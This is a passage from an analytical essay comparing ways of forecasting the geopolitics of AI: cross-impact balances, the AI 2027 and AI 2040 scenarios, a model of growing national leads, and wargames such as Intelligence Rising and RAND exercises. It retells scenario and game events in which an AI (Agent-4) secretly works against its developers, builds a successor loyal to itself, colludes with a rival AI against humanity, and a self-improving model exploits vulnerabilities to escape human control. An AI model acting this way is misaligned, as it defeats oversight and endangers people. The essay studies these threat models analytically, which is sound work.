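The deeper objection is that the world may be out of equilibrium much of the time. The combination of fast AI, open rivalry and restricted chips looks a good deal like 2026, yet it is inconsistent in the original example. In the German study, the simulated panel's description of 2025 is also out of equilibrium under the panel's own scores, so keeping only consistent scenarios would have excluded the panel's picture of the present.

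Defenders can reply that an inconsistent present is informative, because it shows which variables are under pressure to change and in which direction. The Cascade team uses its model this way, looking for combinations close to today's world from which succession leads to the Hope Attractor. It has found one that is two social and two material steps away. But if the transition itself does the damage, where it leads matters less. Ross and Ross add random shocks to their simulations, yet they acknowledge that their model still moves between equilibria and doesn't explicitly represent a sudden break with the old order. They also record only one settled state every five years, so a model of AI and geopolitics built like theirs could miss a blockade of Taiwan that began in 2031 and ended in 2033.

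## A detailed story backed by a model: AI 2027 and AI 2040

Cross-impact balances can show which states support one another, but they are weak on the dates and order of events, which a detailed story has to supply. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is one such story, in which faster AI progress and the US–China race drive each other until people lose control of AI. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI, and its publisher, the AI Futures Project, also builds forecasting models.

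The team wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then asked what would happen next and wrote the following period, continuing until they reached an ending. They scrapped the draft and started over many times. They extrapolated trends, ran about 25 tabletop exercises (a kind of wargame) and took comments from more than 100 people. Their first ending was a catastrophe, and they later added a more hopeful branch that starts from roughly the same premises.

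Kokotajlo and colleagues say they aim for predictive accuracy and recommend neither ending. They chose 2027 because it was their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most of what people can do. Their median estimates were somewhat later, so they thought AGI was more likely to arrive after the story's date than before it.

### Two loops and a committee vote

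The first loop is automated AI R&D. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, builds models that are especially good at AI research, and each model helps produce the next. The second loop is the race with China, whose leading company in the story is DeepCent. The speed-up in the table is OpenBrain's rate of algorithmic progress relative to its rate without AI help.

| Date in the story | Speed-up | Events between the two countries |
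|---|---|---|
| Early to mid-2026 | 1.5× | China, six months behind and with 12% of the world's AI computing power, starts to nationalise its AI research |
| Early 2027 | 3× | China steals OpenBrain's Agent-2 model, and the US retaliates with cyberattacks |
| August 2027 | 25× | China is two months behind. The US tightens export controls and ignores Chinese approaches about arms control |
| September–October 2027 | 50× | OpenBrain's staff find signs that its newest model, Agent-4, is working against them |
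| November 2027 | – | China, now three months behind, offers major concessions for a pause, and the president declines |

The first loop makes the second more dangerous. At 25 times the normal speed, two months bring about four years of ordinary algorithmic progress, so even a short lead looks decisive to both governments. The race then affects how they treat warnings about the technology. *Introducing AI 2027*, a summary by co-author Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, describes both countries cutting corners on safety.

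The loops lead to the same decision in October 2027, when a committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. Pausing could give China the lead. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to Agent-4, the American and Chinese AIs make a deal at humanity's expense, and in 2030 they kill almost everyone.

In the slowdown ending, the same committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and trains a more transparent model that speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. To protect the American lead despite the slower research, the president closes the competing projects of five other companies and moves most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world total rises from 20% to 50%. The race therefore still shapes events after the vote.

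### What the team calculated and what it judged

Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* lists five supporting forecasts, on computing power, timelines, takeoff (the climb from automated coding to superintelligence), AI goals and security. Two of these bear on geopolitics. The computing forecast breaks down the world's chips by country, and the security forecast covers how well companies can protect their models from theft. None of the five predicts how governments will behave.

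For the research loop, AI Futures Project's *Takeoff Forecast* estimates how long human researchers would need to get from one milestone to the next without AI help, and how much AI would speed them up. It estimates that getting from a superhuman AI researcher to one vastly better than any human would take 19 years of human work, with a 25-fold speed-up at the first milestone and a 250-fold speed-up at the second. As an illustration, if the speed-up rises by a constant percentage with each year's worth of work, the 19 years of work would take about three and a half months. In the story, this step takes three months, from August to November 2027.

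But the 19-year figure is a judgement, with an 80% range of 2.3 to 380 years. Across that range, the same calculation gives anything from two weeks to six years. The story has superintelligence arriving in December 2027. The forecast's median is April 2028 and its range runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100, so a reader who sees only the story can't tell how uncertain the date is.

The political steps rest on the authors' judgement, informed by the wargames, and not on a calculation of this kind. These steps include China's decision to merge its laboratories, the president's refusal of a treaty and the committee's vote. If two of the ten committee members changed their minds, the story would reach its other ending. Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge some of this uncertainty. In a footnote on how the Pentagon pays OpenBrain, they say they are "not at all confident" in the arrangement and chose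 it to be concrete.

The team's later forecasts separate AI from politics even more sharply. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives dates conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. A treaty, a blockade of Taiwan or a nationalised laboratory would break that condition. So the model covers the research loop, and the effect of geopolitics on AI has to be written into the story.

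### Behind the story, then ahead of it

Because the story gives dates, its team could check its predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the numerical predictions for 2025 with what had happened and found that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

Performance on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, was well behind the story, in which AI agents scored 85% by mid-2025. The best real score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue, at about $20 billion a year, slightly exceeded the predicted $18 billion. The 65% depends on the method of averaging. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over categories of prediction. The mean over individual predictions was 75% and the median was 84%, but they consider those figures a worse indicator.

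They calculated that at 65% of the predicted pace, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of taking up all of 2027. When they also allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, it moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. In July 2026 they added that new data put the pace at about 75%, and by August their estimate was 70–90%.

In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it historically had, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which is five months ahead of the story. In February, the speed-up from AI had been one of the quantities running behind the story.

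These findings are compatible because the February grade averages many quantities, while the November one concerns one quantity at one company. But that quantity drives the whole research loop, so being ahead on it matters more than being behind on a coding test. It is also uncertain, as METR would not have been surprised by any overall acceleration between 1.3-fold and threefold.

The November figure counted against the model, because less than three months earlier even the most aggressive of the team's model-based forecasts had put the probability of a speed-up this large by November below 4%. In August the team had tried three ways of anchoring the model and found that they gave similar dates for fully automated coding, which it took as a somewhat encouraging sign of robustness. Evidently the three methods could agree and still miss the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues examined several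 explanations for the miss without reaching a firm conclusion.

All of them now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

### Grading the geopolitics

The 65% and 75% figures provide little evidence about whether the second loop is right. Its steps need to be graded separately, and those grades are more mixed.

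The gap between the countries looks about right. DeepCent is six months behind in the story's mid-2026, and Dan Wang estimated in November 2026 that the gap was six to nine months.

In AI 2027, China doesn't steal Agent-2 until February 2027. So far, Chinese companies have had an easier way to learn from American models, through distillation. Just Security reports that in February 2026 three leading US developers disclosed "industrial-scale extraction attacks" on their models. Distillation on this scale could keep China close to the US without the theft of any model weights. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered an alleged spy in October 2026, but the suspect is reportedly a Saudi national, so the case is weak evidence for the scenario's account of Chinese espionage.

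The story missed Washington's move away from strict export controls. Asia Society's *Can the United States and China Find a New Equilibrium on Trade* said the president had sidelined officials pushing for strict controls and had floated selling advanced AI chips to China. A Hoover Institution news roundup lists a February 2026 Reuters report that a trade détente was leading Washington to shelve important technology curbs. The rule on rented computing power then tightened controls in November, nine months earlier than in the story. The story does not include the trade détente among its causes.

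The US government got involved earlier than the story predicted, and with more conflict. In the story, the Pentagon starts contracting with OpenBrain in late 2026. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* notes that Anthropic signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025. In February 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop certain limits on military use of its models, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. It also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which the story's White House considers using in August 2027. An appeals court upheld the supply-chain designation in September 2026, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

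FutureSearch, a forecasting company, compares this dispute with a passage in which OpenBrain sidelines or fires employees who sympathise with AI safety. The comparison is generous to the scenario, because in the story the government and the leading company grow closer and push out individuals, whereas in reality the government tried to exclude a leading company.

The Chinese state's involvement in AI is behind the story's schedule. The plan for a national network of data centres resembles the story's giant state-backed site, but it was still a draft. Moonshot, Tencent and Z.AI remain separate companies, whereas the story's Chinese laboratories are sharing models and dividing up tasks by late 2026.

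FutureSearch disagreed with the timing in AI 2027 from the start. In 2025 its forecasters adapted the AI 2027 team's timelines model and put the median date for a superhuman coder at 2032, citing research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and government intervention. The team's own forecasts moved towards this view over that year, and by January 2026 Lifland's median was early 2032. In April 2026 FutureSearch said that many of the details it had found far-fetched now seemed "scarily close", and moved its median one year earlier, to 2031. It also noted that China was largely absent from events, and for that reason expected China to matter less in future.

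That conclusion may have been premature. FutureSearch acknowledged that China's activities might not be public, and the November chip rule has since made China central to American AI policy again. Still, the evidence that AI is speeding up AI research is now much stronger than the evidence that a centralised Chinese project is forcing America to cut corners.

### Ten steps at 90%

The obvious objection to a story like this is that many steps must all happen for it to come true. If each of ten steps has a 90% chance *given that all the earlier steps have happened*, the whole story has about a 35% chance. The steps' dependence on one another doesn't raise that total, because the 90% figures already include it. At 80% per step the total is 11%, and AI 2027 has far more than ten steps.

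Kokotajlo and colleagues accept that being concrete means "depicting one of many possible futures". But they say that working through a concrete path helps them see connections they would otherwise have missed, and lets others evaluate years later who was right. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, adds that a plan is more likely to contain hidden difficulties or contradictions if nobody has worked through it concretely. The World Economic Forum's grid illustrates his point, because it has conflict affecting adoption in opposite ways.

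A story's ending can also be more likely than the exact sequence of events leading to it. If China fails to steal a model, distillation may still keep it close to the United States. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the ten steps has a substitute that works 70% of the time when the step fails. Each stage then succeeds with a probability of 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7, or 97%. The chance of reaching the end is about 74%, compared with about 35% for the story exactly as written.

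I am wary of taking much comfort from that, since nobody has estimated the substitutes. A better defence of the story is that it can be graded. In an earlier scenario, from August 2021, Kokotajlo predicted sweeping export controls on AI chips more than a year before Washington imposed them. That was a success on a geopolitical question, though the team chose which successes to mention. Grading works less well for the parts that matter most, because two years of grades on benchmarks, contracts and chip rules can't show whether a frightened committee would vote to continue.

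### AI 2040: a recommendation with predictions inside it

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a second scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, which arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

The team says the agreement is a recommendation, not their best guess about what will happen, but they do predict the effects the plan would have once in place. So if 2029 passes without a deal, that won't count against the forecast, and nobody can check the predicted effects unless governments adopt something like the plan. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that these effects include an economy that roughly doubles every year even during the slowdown, with only 8% of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s.

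Under the team's method, "scenario scrutiny", anyone proposing a policy should try to write a detailed, plausible story in which it succeeds, and see where the story becomes hard to write. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a plan in which the two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate all existing chips, and move them into data centres that both sides can audit. Companies would have to publish their AI research, though not the models themselves. The plan assumes each side will cheat if it can.

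The plan also rests on political assumptions. China has a reason to sign because it is losing the race and would be better off with an enforced tie. The United States has less reason. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* observes that in the scenario the US government acts in the best interests of itself and the world, while the Chinese government acts as it would in real life. That is reasonable in a recommendation to the US government, but it skips one of the hardest steps, getting the United States to sign. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan describes in detail how to make computing power visible but lacks procedures for deciding what to do with that information.

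Real negotiations are still far from an agreement. At the first official US–China talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, the United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. Carnegie Endowment (2026) concludes that the two sides expected different conversations.

Under the team's newer forecasts, the scenario's 2029 deal could also come too late. In November 2026, the team's members gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, again assuming no deliberate slowdown. They now call for an industry-wide pause first and an international agreement afterwards.

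### What happens if the agreement breaks down

The team doesn't expect the agreement to last. It cites the START nuclear treaties, which collapsed after thirty years, and thinks even a well-run total pause would plausibly fail within about a decade. It therefore wants to use the time to make AI safer, mostly by adding computing power instead of inventing more efficient algorithms, which are harder to contain. But the extra computing power would be available for a race if the agreement failed.

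The proposed safeguard is "mutually assured compute destruction". China builds its new data centres in Canada and America builds its own in Mongolia, where each country's centres are exposed to the other's armed forces. If the agreement dissolves, America and Canada move to seize the Chinese centres, and China destroys them to keep them out of American hands. In Mongolia the roles are reversed. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) had proposed a similar idea, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states threaten sabotage to deter one another from seeking sole dominance in AI.

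In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson argues that the plan could make a breakdown much worse. Computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, and the team estimates that each tenfold increase makes a runaway research loop about five times faster. Applied to a loop that would have taken a year in 2030, those figures give:

| Agreement breaks down in | Computing power | Speed of the research loop | Time taken |
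|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1× | 1× | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100× | 25× | About 15 days |
| 2040 | 10,000× | 625× | About 14 hours |

Although the bottom row extrapolates far from the fivefold estimate, the trend matters politically. Slower AI progress eases the rivalry for a time, but the growing stock of chips makes the peace more fragile. The longer the agreement lasts, the more a country could gain by secretly breaking it, and the more it has to fear that its rival will do so first.

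Davidson's main doubt is whether governments would carry out the threat. If America cheated, China could strike the American data centres, but it would then lose its own. Each country would keep some older chips in storage, but most of those are American, so China would go from having about half of America's computing power to a tenth. In the scenario, the first move is to seize the rival's data centres. This is more tempting than bombing them, but the plan then relies on the owner to destroy its own property quickly. The cheating country might also have copied its models elsewhere by then.

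Davidson leans towards limiting chips first and letting software improve slowly, because it is easier for a government to add chips later than to persuade anyone to destroy them. The drawbacks are that software leaks more easily to secret projects and the resulting AI may be harder to understand. *Plan A by AI 2040* is more hopeful about stability, and cites an argument that powerful AI could enforce promises between states that cannot trust each other today. If so, AI progress would strengthen the agreement as well as threaten it, and the outcome would depend on which effect came first.

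### A six-week delay

The AI Futures Project has also applied its modelling to a smaller decision. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The project's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) estimates that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

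That is about 5–7% of the six weeks. Anthropic's smaller-scale research and its competitors' work continue during the delay, which probably explains much of the difference. Moving every later date in a scenario back by six weeks would have overstated the effect at least 14-fold.

The estimate is also relevant to the usual argument against pausing, that it would hand the lead to China. Two or three days is less than 2% of a lead of six to nine months, so the delay would barely reduce the lead, just as it would barely slow AI. The estimate doesn't count other benefits the six weeks might bring, such as making Anthropic's models harder to steal. It would also need revising if other companies also delayed, or sped up to take advantage.

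## The argument that one variable decides the rest: "Modelling the geopolitics of AI development"

The AI Futures Project's stories rely on many political details to get from one year to the next. Amadori, Alfour and colleagues (2025) leave out nearly all of these details in *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*. They argue that fast AI progress makes geopolitics *easier* to predict, because "a single factor (namely, access to AI capabilities) overwhelmingly determines geopolitical outcomes". The four of them work in London, at ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligence, and at Conjecture, an AI company.

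### From a small lead to three endings

The argument assumes that governments reach no agreement capable of stopping dangerous AI development. Once AI has automated the main bottlenecks in AI research, the country with the best AI also improves its AI fastest, so its lead can only grow. It can turn that lead into military power, and eventually into a *decisive strategic advantage*, enough power to overwhelm everyone else. Superpowers that expect this will race to get there first, with heavy state backing.

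The race then ends in one of three ways. One country wins and dominates the world. Or people lose control of the AI, which leads to human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Or a country that is behind realises it will soon have lost for good and attacks the leader's AI programme while it still can, which starts a war between major powers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) traces the worry about this last ending to Thucydides, and analysts have long regarded uneven growth between states as a cause of war. By contrast, a paper in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) argues that faster development could make the world more stable.

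Even if the argument is right, access to AI only narrows the future to three endings, and other variables determine which one happens. An attack is likely only if the laggard can see how far behind it is, which depends on how predictable AI research is and how well the leader hides its work. Whether people lose control depends on how hard the technology is to control.

Amadori and colleagues argue that middle powers can do little about any of this. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay a superpower by withholding chips or chipmaking equipment, but only until it builds its own supply chain, probably within a few years. Some middle powers have nuclear weapons, but a nuclear threat against an AI programme would be an unreliable deterrent because it would have a vague trigger and no smaller steps before catastrophe.

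The remaining option, which "Modelling the geopolitics of AI development" calls the "Vassal's Wager", is to ally with one superpower and hope it wins. That superpower has to develop superintelligence first, keep control of it, avoid a major war, and then respect its ally's sovereignty although nothing forces it to. If, for illustration, those four conditions have chances of 50%, 80%, 80% and 70%, each assuming the earlier ones are met, the wager succeeds about 22% of the time.

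Others see more options for middle powers. Forethought suggests that they bargain with the United States while it still needs their help to beat China. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues that they could build competitive frontier models by pooling their resources. But it puts the US share of the world's AI computing power at about 75% and China's at 15%, which leaves 10% for everyone else combined. That is two-thirds of what China has, so a coalition might follow the leaders closely, as Chinese companies do, but would struggle to overtake them.

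If AI progress levels off before AI can automate AI research, Amadori and colleagues think the future becomes harder to predict, because no single factor dominates. They list risks for this case rather than forecasting it in detail. Weaker AI might still undermine nuclear deterrence, concentrate power by putting people out of work, or manipulate the public on a huge scale. They consider democracies especially vulnerable to manipulation. Middle powers would lose diplomatic leverage if foreign companies automated much of their economies.

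### Does the lead have to grow?

The growing lead carries most of the argument, and a simple illustrative model shows what it depends on. Let *L* be the leader's AI capability and *F* the follower's:

- d*L*/d*t* = *gL*
- d*F*/d*t* = *gF* + *s*(*L* − *F*)

Both grow at the rate *g* through their own research. The follower also closes part of the gap at the rate *s*, by reading published work, hiring people, and distilling or stealing the leader's models. Subtracting the second equation from the first shows that the absolute gap, *L* − *F*, grows at the rate *g* − *s*, so it widens if *g* exceeds *s*. But the gap as a share of *L* shrinks at the rate *s*, however large *g* is.

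Suppose the leader starts at 100 and the follower at 80, with *g* = 0.7 a year (capability doubles roughly annually) and *s* = 0.3:

| Year (illustrative) | Leader | Follower | Absolute gap | Gap relative to leader | Follower's lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 80 | 20 | 20% | 3.8 months |
| 2 | 406 | 361 | 45 | 11% | 2.0 months |
| 5 | 3,312 | 3,164 | 148 | 4.5% | 0.8 months |

The leader's advantage has grown more than sevenfold by one measure and has nearly vanished by the other two. Which measure matters depends on what the leader has to do with its AI. A rival two months behind has time to respond if the leader needs six months to turn better AI into a way of disabling the rival's nuclear forces, but not if the leader needs only a week.

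Amadori and colleagues could fairly reply that automated research makes growth faster than exponential. Suppose each country's growth rate rises in proportion to its own capability, so that *gL* becomes *aL*² and *gF* becomes *aF*². The relative gap then changes at the rate *aF* − *s*, and it widens as soon as the follower's own growth rate, *aF*, exceeds *s*. From the same starting point, with the leader again growing at 0.7 to begin with, the relative gap goes from 20% to about 36% in a year. (After 17 months the leader's capability becomes infinite, which just means that the model has stopped being any use.)

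Oddly, the follower's lag falls during that year, from 4.3 months to 2.9. The follower takes less time to match each level the leader reaches, but the leader now advances much further each month.

Closed research can also reverse the result and widen the relative gap if the follower's own research is slower than the leader's, for instance because it has fewer chips. If *s* drops to zero but both countries grow at the same exponential rate, the relative gap only stops shrinking. With a growth rate of 0.5 for the follower and 0.7 for the leader, and *s* at zero, the relative gap grows from 20% to 71% in five years. With *s* at 0.3, it settles at 40% and the lag at about nine months.

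### How many months behind?

Most of the available evidence is about how far open-weight models, which can be downloaded, lag behind closed ones. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so their lag is also a rough guide to China's. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures how long ago a public closed model first matched an open model's score. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects the research group's own estimates. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and the British government's AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* both cover hacking ability.

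| Ability tested | Period | Lag behind the best public closed models |
|---|---|---|
| General (Epoch AI) | To October 2025 | About 3 months |
| General (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | About 4 months |
| General (Raschka) | 3 December 2026 | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese), 177 for Amazon Ergo (American) |
| Hacking (AISI) | Most of 2025 | 6–10 months |
| Hacking (AISI) | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
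| Hacking (Barry) | October 2026 | 6–7 months for GLM-5.3 (Chinese) |

The measured lag depends heavily on the choice of test, and also on the date. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 4–6 months on public benchmarks but 8–10 months on private ones, whose data outsiders can't see. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. 29 days later, its lag had grown to 93 days only because time had passed.

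These figures don't show followers steadily catching up or falling further behind. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* puts the lag higher, at 6–18 months, but also calls it stable. The model produces a stable lag when the follower has slower research of its own and keeps learning from the leader. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian foreign policy institute oiip, describes a "rubber band" that keeps pulling open models back towards the frontier and gives smaller states access to advanced AI.

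But a stable lag is weak evidence against a growing lead, because a lag measured in months can stay level or shrink while the gap in capability widens. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, so three months may now cover as much progress as six used to. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, was only 95 days behind at launch by Raschka's measure. Yet *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that it scored 32.2% in a British and American test of hacking ability, against an average of 76.2% for top US models.

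All these comparisons also use public models, but the argument concerns the best AI a country has for doing research, released or not. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The American lead could easily be larger than the public lag, though it could also be smaller, because Chinese laboratories may be holding models back too.

Keeping a model private doesn't stop others from reaching the same ability. Anthropic gave only selected users access to Claude Mythos Preview, the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself. About five months later, Z.AI released GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report for Anthropic that this model can do the same.

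### When politics can be left out

A modeller can safely omit a variable if changing it wouldn't change the answer. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), comes close to testing this for government policy. It models two competing economies and the gaps between them in technology, AI adoption and hardware. Across thousands of simulations with widely varying assumptions, some early leads fade as technology spreads, while others compound into dominance.

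Sytsma then modelled countermeasures by the follower. When the leader's income was already five times the follower's, a package called "full stack denial" prevented lasting dominance in over 90% of cases driven by investment and wide use of AI. The package worked in only 12% of cases where AI was rapidly improving itself, according to *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a shorter article about the model. This supports Amadori and colleagues in the situation they care most about, since politics matters much less once a self-improving leader is far ahead. But weaker measures taken earlier worked better than strong ones taken late, so politics matters most while the gap is still small, as it is now. Sytsma also found that a leader can become dominant without self-improving AI by reinvesting its profits, so the plateau case could end in dominance too.

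The simulations leave out loss of control, and they don't cover every way that governments might respond. In terms of the gap model, the main responses work as follows:

| Response | Effect in the gap model | Role in Amadori and colleagues' argument |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage and distillation | Raise *s* | They expect state-level security, and no copying narrows the lead |
| Withholding chips or equipment | Slows the target's own growth | Only a delay, until superpowers have domestic suppliers |
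| Alliances | Pool chips and talent | The junior partner gives up its autonomy without changing the race |
| Attack on the leader's programme | Cuts the leader's growth | One of the three endings |
| Agreement | Slows everyone | Absent by assumption |

Copying is the most important omission. In AI 2027, stealing one model lets China stay in the race, and in reality distillation has helped Chinese companies keep up. Whether that continues depends partly on how far American companies and the US government go to prevent it, so *s* is partly a political variable. Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a republished essay, treats how easily a breakthrough can be copied and how far AI will advance as separate questions. That seems the better choice, although it adds a variable.

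Assuming no agreement is legitimate if the aim is to show what happens without one. But this assumption can't show how likely an agreement is, because it rules out the possibility that the growing danger changes anyone's mind. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a game-theoretic analysis, allows the danger to change governments' choices. Its key variable is how harmful governments think losing control would be, and above a certain level of harm, a moratorium is in each country's own interest.

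For illustration, suppose each superpower values winning at 100, losing at −100 and a mutual halt at 10. If either country races, there is a 20% chance of losing control of AI, an outcome each values at −*C*. A country that secretly breaks the halt wins unless control is lost, so its expected value is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2*C*. If *C* is 200, that is 40, and cheating is better than keeping the halt. If *C* is 400, it is 0, and keeping the halt is better. But even then, a country that *thinks* its rival is racing should race too, since it expects −80 if it does (with even odds of winning) and −160 if it doesn't. So even governments that greatly fear losing control would need a way to check that the other is keeping the halt.

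Governments may also disagree about what AI will do. In *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues had themselves sorted expert opinion into three camps, only one of which expects the first country with sufficiently advanced AI to overpower the rest. They warned that such different expectations make the situation volatile. Two governments with identical AI could then behave quite differently, one racing and the other seeing little to race for, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that one variable decides the rest. The paper also describes a feedback that the later argument assumes does not occur. Relations may deteriorate while governments wait to learn which camp is right, and once they know, they may have too little time or goodwill left to reach an agreement.

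## Letting actors respond to one another: the Intelligence Rising game and automated planning

Two governments with identical AI might behave differently, and one way to explore how is to have people play them in a game. Nobody has to decide beforehand how strongly rivalry affects AI progress, because the effect emerges from the players' moves, as when one team restricts chips and another chooses how to respond. *Automated planning*, in which software searches for sequences of permitted actions, can produce similar chains of events without players.

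### The AI race as a tabletop game

In *Intelligence Rising*, players act for the American and Chinese governments and for AI companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft or Baidu. A game typically has four teams, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). Each turn, a team divides its resources between making AI more capable and making it safer, and chooses its political moves. Research follows a *technology tree*, a chart in which some capabilities unlock others. Teams can act in secret, so a government may not know how close its rival is to AGI. A facilitator decides what results from the moves, sometimes by changing the odds of an event.

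TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers as players. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator ruled that this made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. Research breakthroughs then brought human-level AI within reach by 2027, and no team spent anything on safety that turn. In 2027 one team deployed a powerful model without being sure it was safe. The model improved itself, found software vulnerabilities that let it escape human control, and eventually wiped out humanity.

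The players were responsible for the chip ban, the neglect of safety and the reckless deployment, but the moderator, Ross Gruetzemacher, supplied the link from the chip ban to Taiwan. That link is an assumption, like a score in a cross-impact balance, although players can dispute it during the game. TIME points out that the designers expect very powerful and probably dangerous AI within a few years and built this view into the rules. Gruetzemacher wants players to leave with "a more visceral sense" of how fast things can go wrong. That is a reasonable aim for training, but it makes the number of games that end in disaster a poor guide to the real danger.

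The players' choices along the way are more informative. A 2024 review by the game's developers draws on facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years. In these games, AI companies generally raced each other, and often neglected safety internally while stressing it to governments. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying its AI. Axios reports that the developers think this danger has been growing. Such use of force is also one of the three endings in Amadori and colleagues' argument. In the game, players chose it themselves, though under rules written by people who expect AI to be transformative.

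The outcomes varied widely. In some games, players reached international agreements and then had to worry about whether they would hold. Weak cybersecurity and unexpected crises could also change the course of a game. The 43 games were not repetitions of a single experiment, because people who played after the release of ChatGPT knew things about AI that earlier players didn't, and probably took the race more seriously.

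### RAND's Two Moonshots

RAND has run many shorter exercises, called "Day After AGI" games. In October 2025, RAND's Girven reported 52 two-hour runs of nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player hours. That is an average of about 13 players per run and six runs per scenario. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. The participants advise the US president in a meeting led by a simulated national security adviser. In the first turn, they learn from US intelligence that China's leaders have decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading US company says it has reached what it considers AGI and asks for government support.

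Participants had to judge whether either technical claim was true, and they wanted the government to get better at judging such claims. Many recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation to speed up American companies. Some also considered giving the companies access to sensitive or classified data.

They disagreed most about how valuable being first would be. Those who expected a lasting advantage wanted an aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those who worried most about AI's threat to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. All of them had received the same news about AI, so a model with a single arrow from Chinese AI progress to American policy would need another variable for what American officials believe about AGI.

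Two Moonshots can't show how China would react to any of these policies, because nobody played China and its programme was scripted. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that from 2022 his officials had tried to anticipate both countries' moves in the AI race, "playing them against each other". The details are classified.

Some other recent exercises also concentrate on how one government would respond:

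- In RAND's Viral Uplift scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes and causes a pandemic. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, report on ten exercises with 119 participants.
- In Shamir, van Soest and colleagues' *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (2026), 15 to 20 senior officials at a time played cabinet members in Germany, the Netherlands and France.
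- Members of the US Congress considered how to answer simulated Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*.

Such exercises are useful practice for the people who may have to make the decisions, but less useful for predicting how a crisis would unfold, since a real adversary may not follow the script.

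Another option is to calculate both sides' moves. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, uses game theory to model the race as a series of interactions between the United States and China. This lets China choose its own moves, but the modeller has to decide in advance which moves are available and how much each side values the results.

### Planning without a goal

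Automated planning software normally finds a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. A programmer lists the possible actions, the conditions each one requires and the changes it makes. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) replaces the goal with a limit on the number of events. The program it describes, also called Polyscene, looks for every outcome reachable within that limit and returns one story for each.

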